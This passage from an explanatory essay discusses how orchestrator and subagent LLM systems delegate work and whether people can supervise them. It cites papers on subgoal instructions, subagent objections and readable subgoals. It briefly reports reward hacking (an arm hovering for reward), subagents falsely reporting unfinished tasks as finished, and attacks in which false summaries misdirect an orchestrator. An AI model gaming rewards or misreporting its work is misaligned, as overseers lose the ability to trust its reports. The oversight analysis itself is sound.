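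Whether instructions keep their ordinary meaning depends on which models are trained. HiPER's reward doesn't require the model to do what its own subgoals describe, so "clean the cup" could gradually come to mean something else. HiPER limits how far training can move the model from its original behaviour, which should slow such a change but doesn't rule it out. Freezing the subagents gives stronger protection, because the orchestrator has to write instructions that an existing model can follow. Yuan and colleagues report that their orchestrator still worked well with larger models that it hadn't been trained with. This is close to the test of putting a new worker under an old manager, and suggests that the instructions hadn't become a code that only the original subagents could follow.

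Language also makes it easy to relax information hiding. A feudal worker receives only its own command, but an orchestrator can add a sentence explaining what the result is for. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator writes each subagent's instruction and criteria for success, selects the background it needs, and chooses its tools and model. Training only the orchestrator, on examples of good delegation, raised its score on a test of research tasks by 11.5%.

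A subagent that understands the purpose can also object. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets subagents pause and ask for a different subgoal, more information or another tool. The parcel robot's worker could report the locked door and ask for a new waypoint. Under the paper's assumptions, if a subagent needs at least 50 steps to work coherently and the orchestrator can intervene only at the end, the orchestrator has at most a 10% chance of catching a problem within five steps. Letting subagents ask improved success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative on three sets of long tasks. The requests also help train the orchestrator. If a subagent had to ask what its task meant, the orchestrator's instruction was probably unclear, but if the user changed the task halfway through, the orchestrator wasn't to blame.

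The greatest difference is that many subagents never train on a subgoal reward. The arm that hovered above its cube learned to do so because hovering earned reward. A frozen subagent can't learn such a trick from its orchestrator's subtasks, although it may have learned bad habits in earlier training, such as reporting unfinished tasks as finished. With frozen subagents, most of the opportunity to exploit the reward therefore moves from the worker to the manager. If developers train the subagents too, the workers can again learn to exploit their own rewards.

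### Can people supervise a hierarchy more easily?

Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a hierarchy of agents might help people supervise AI systems. A person could judge the top-level agent's few, broad decisions, and that agent would give frequent rewards to train the agents below it. They also warned that the lower agents might not serve the top agent's real aims, just as the top agent might not serve the person's.

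Written subgoals may make delegation easier for people to follow. In its launch announcement, Kimi said K2.5 could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. A person could read 100 instructions much faster than a record of every call. However, subgoals can work without being readable. In SCOPE, the subgoals a language model produced for a game were hard for people to interpret, yet they led to success nearly as often as clear ones written by hand. Designers therefore have to ask for readable subgoals, though readability didn't lower the success rate in that game.

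A readable instruction can still misdirect an obedient subagent. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to clear out a shared drive but keep everything from the legal department. The orchestrator tells a subagent to delete all files older than two years but doesn't mention the exception. The subagent does so and reports success. Someone who compares the instruction with the original request can catch the mistake, but the subagent can't, because it never saw the request. Misdirection can also be deliberate. Zhang describes attacks in which false information in one subagent's summary leads the orchestrator to create the wrong subagent or send work to the wrong place.

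After catching a mistake halfway through, the supervisor still has to find the decision that caused it and work out which subagents are relying on that decision. If a person corrects the orchestrator but not a subagent that is already deleting files, the deletion continues. Zhang found no work that trains a team to respond well to this kind of correction.
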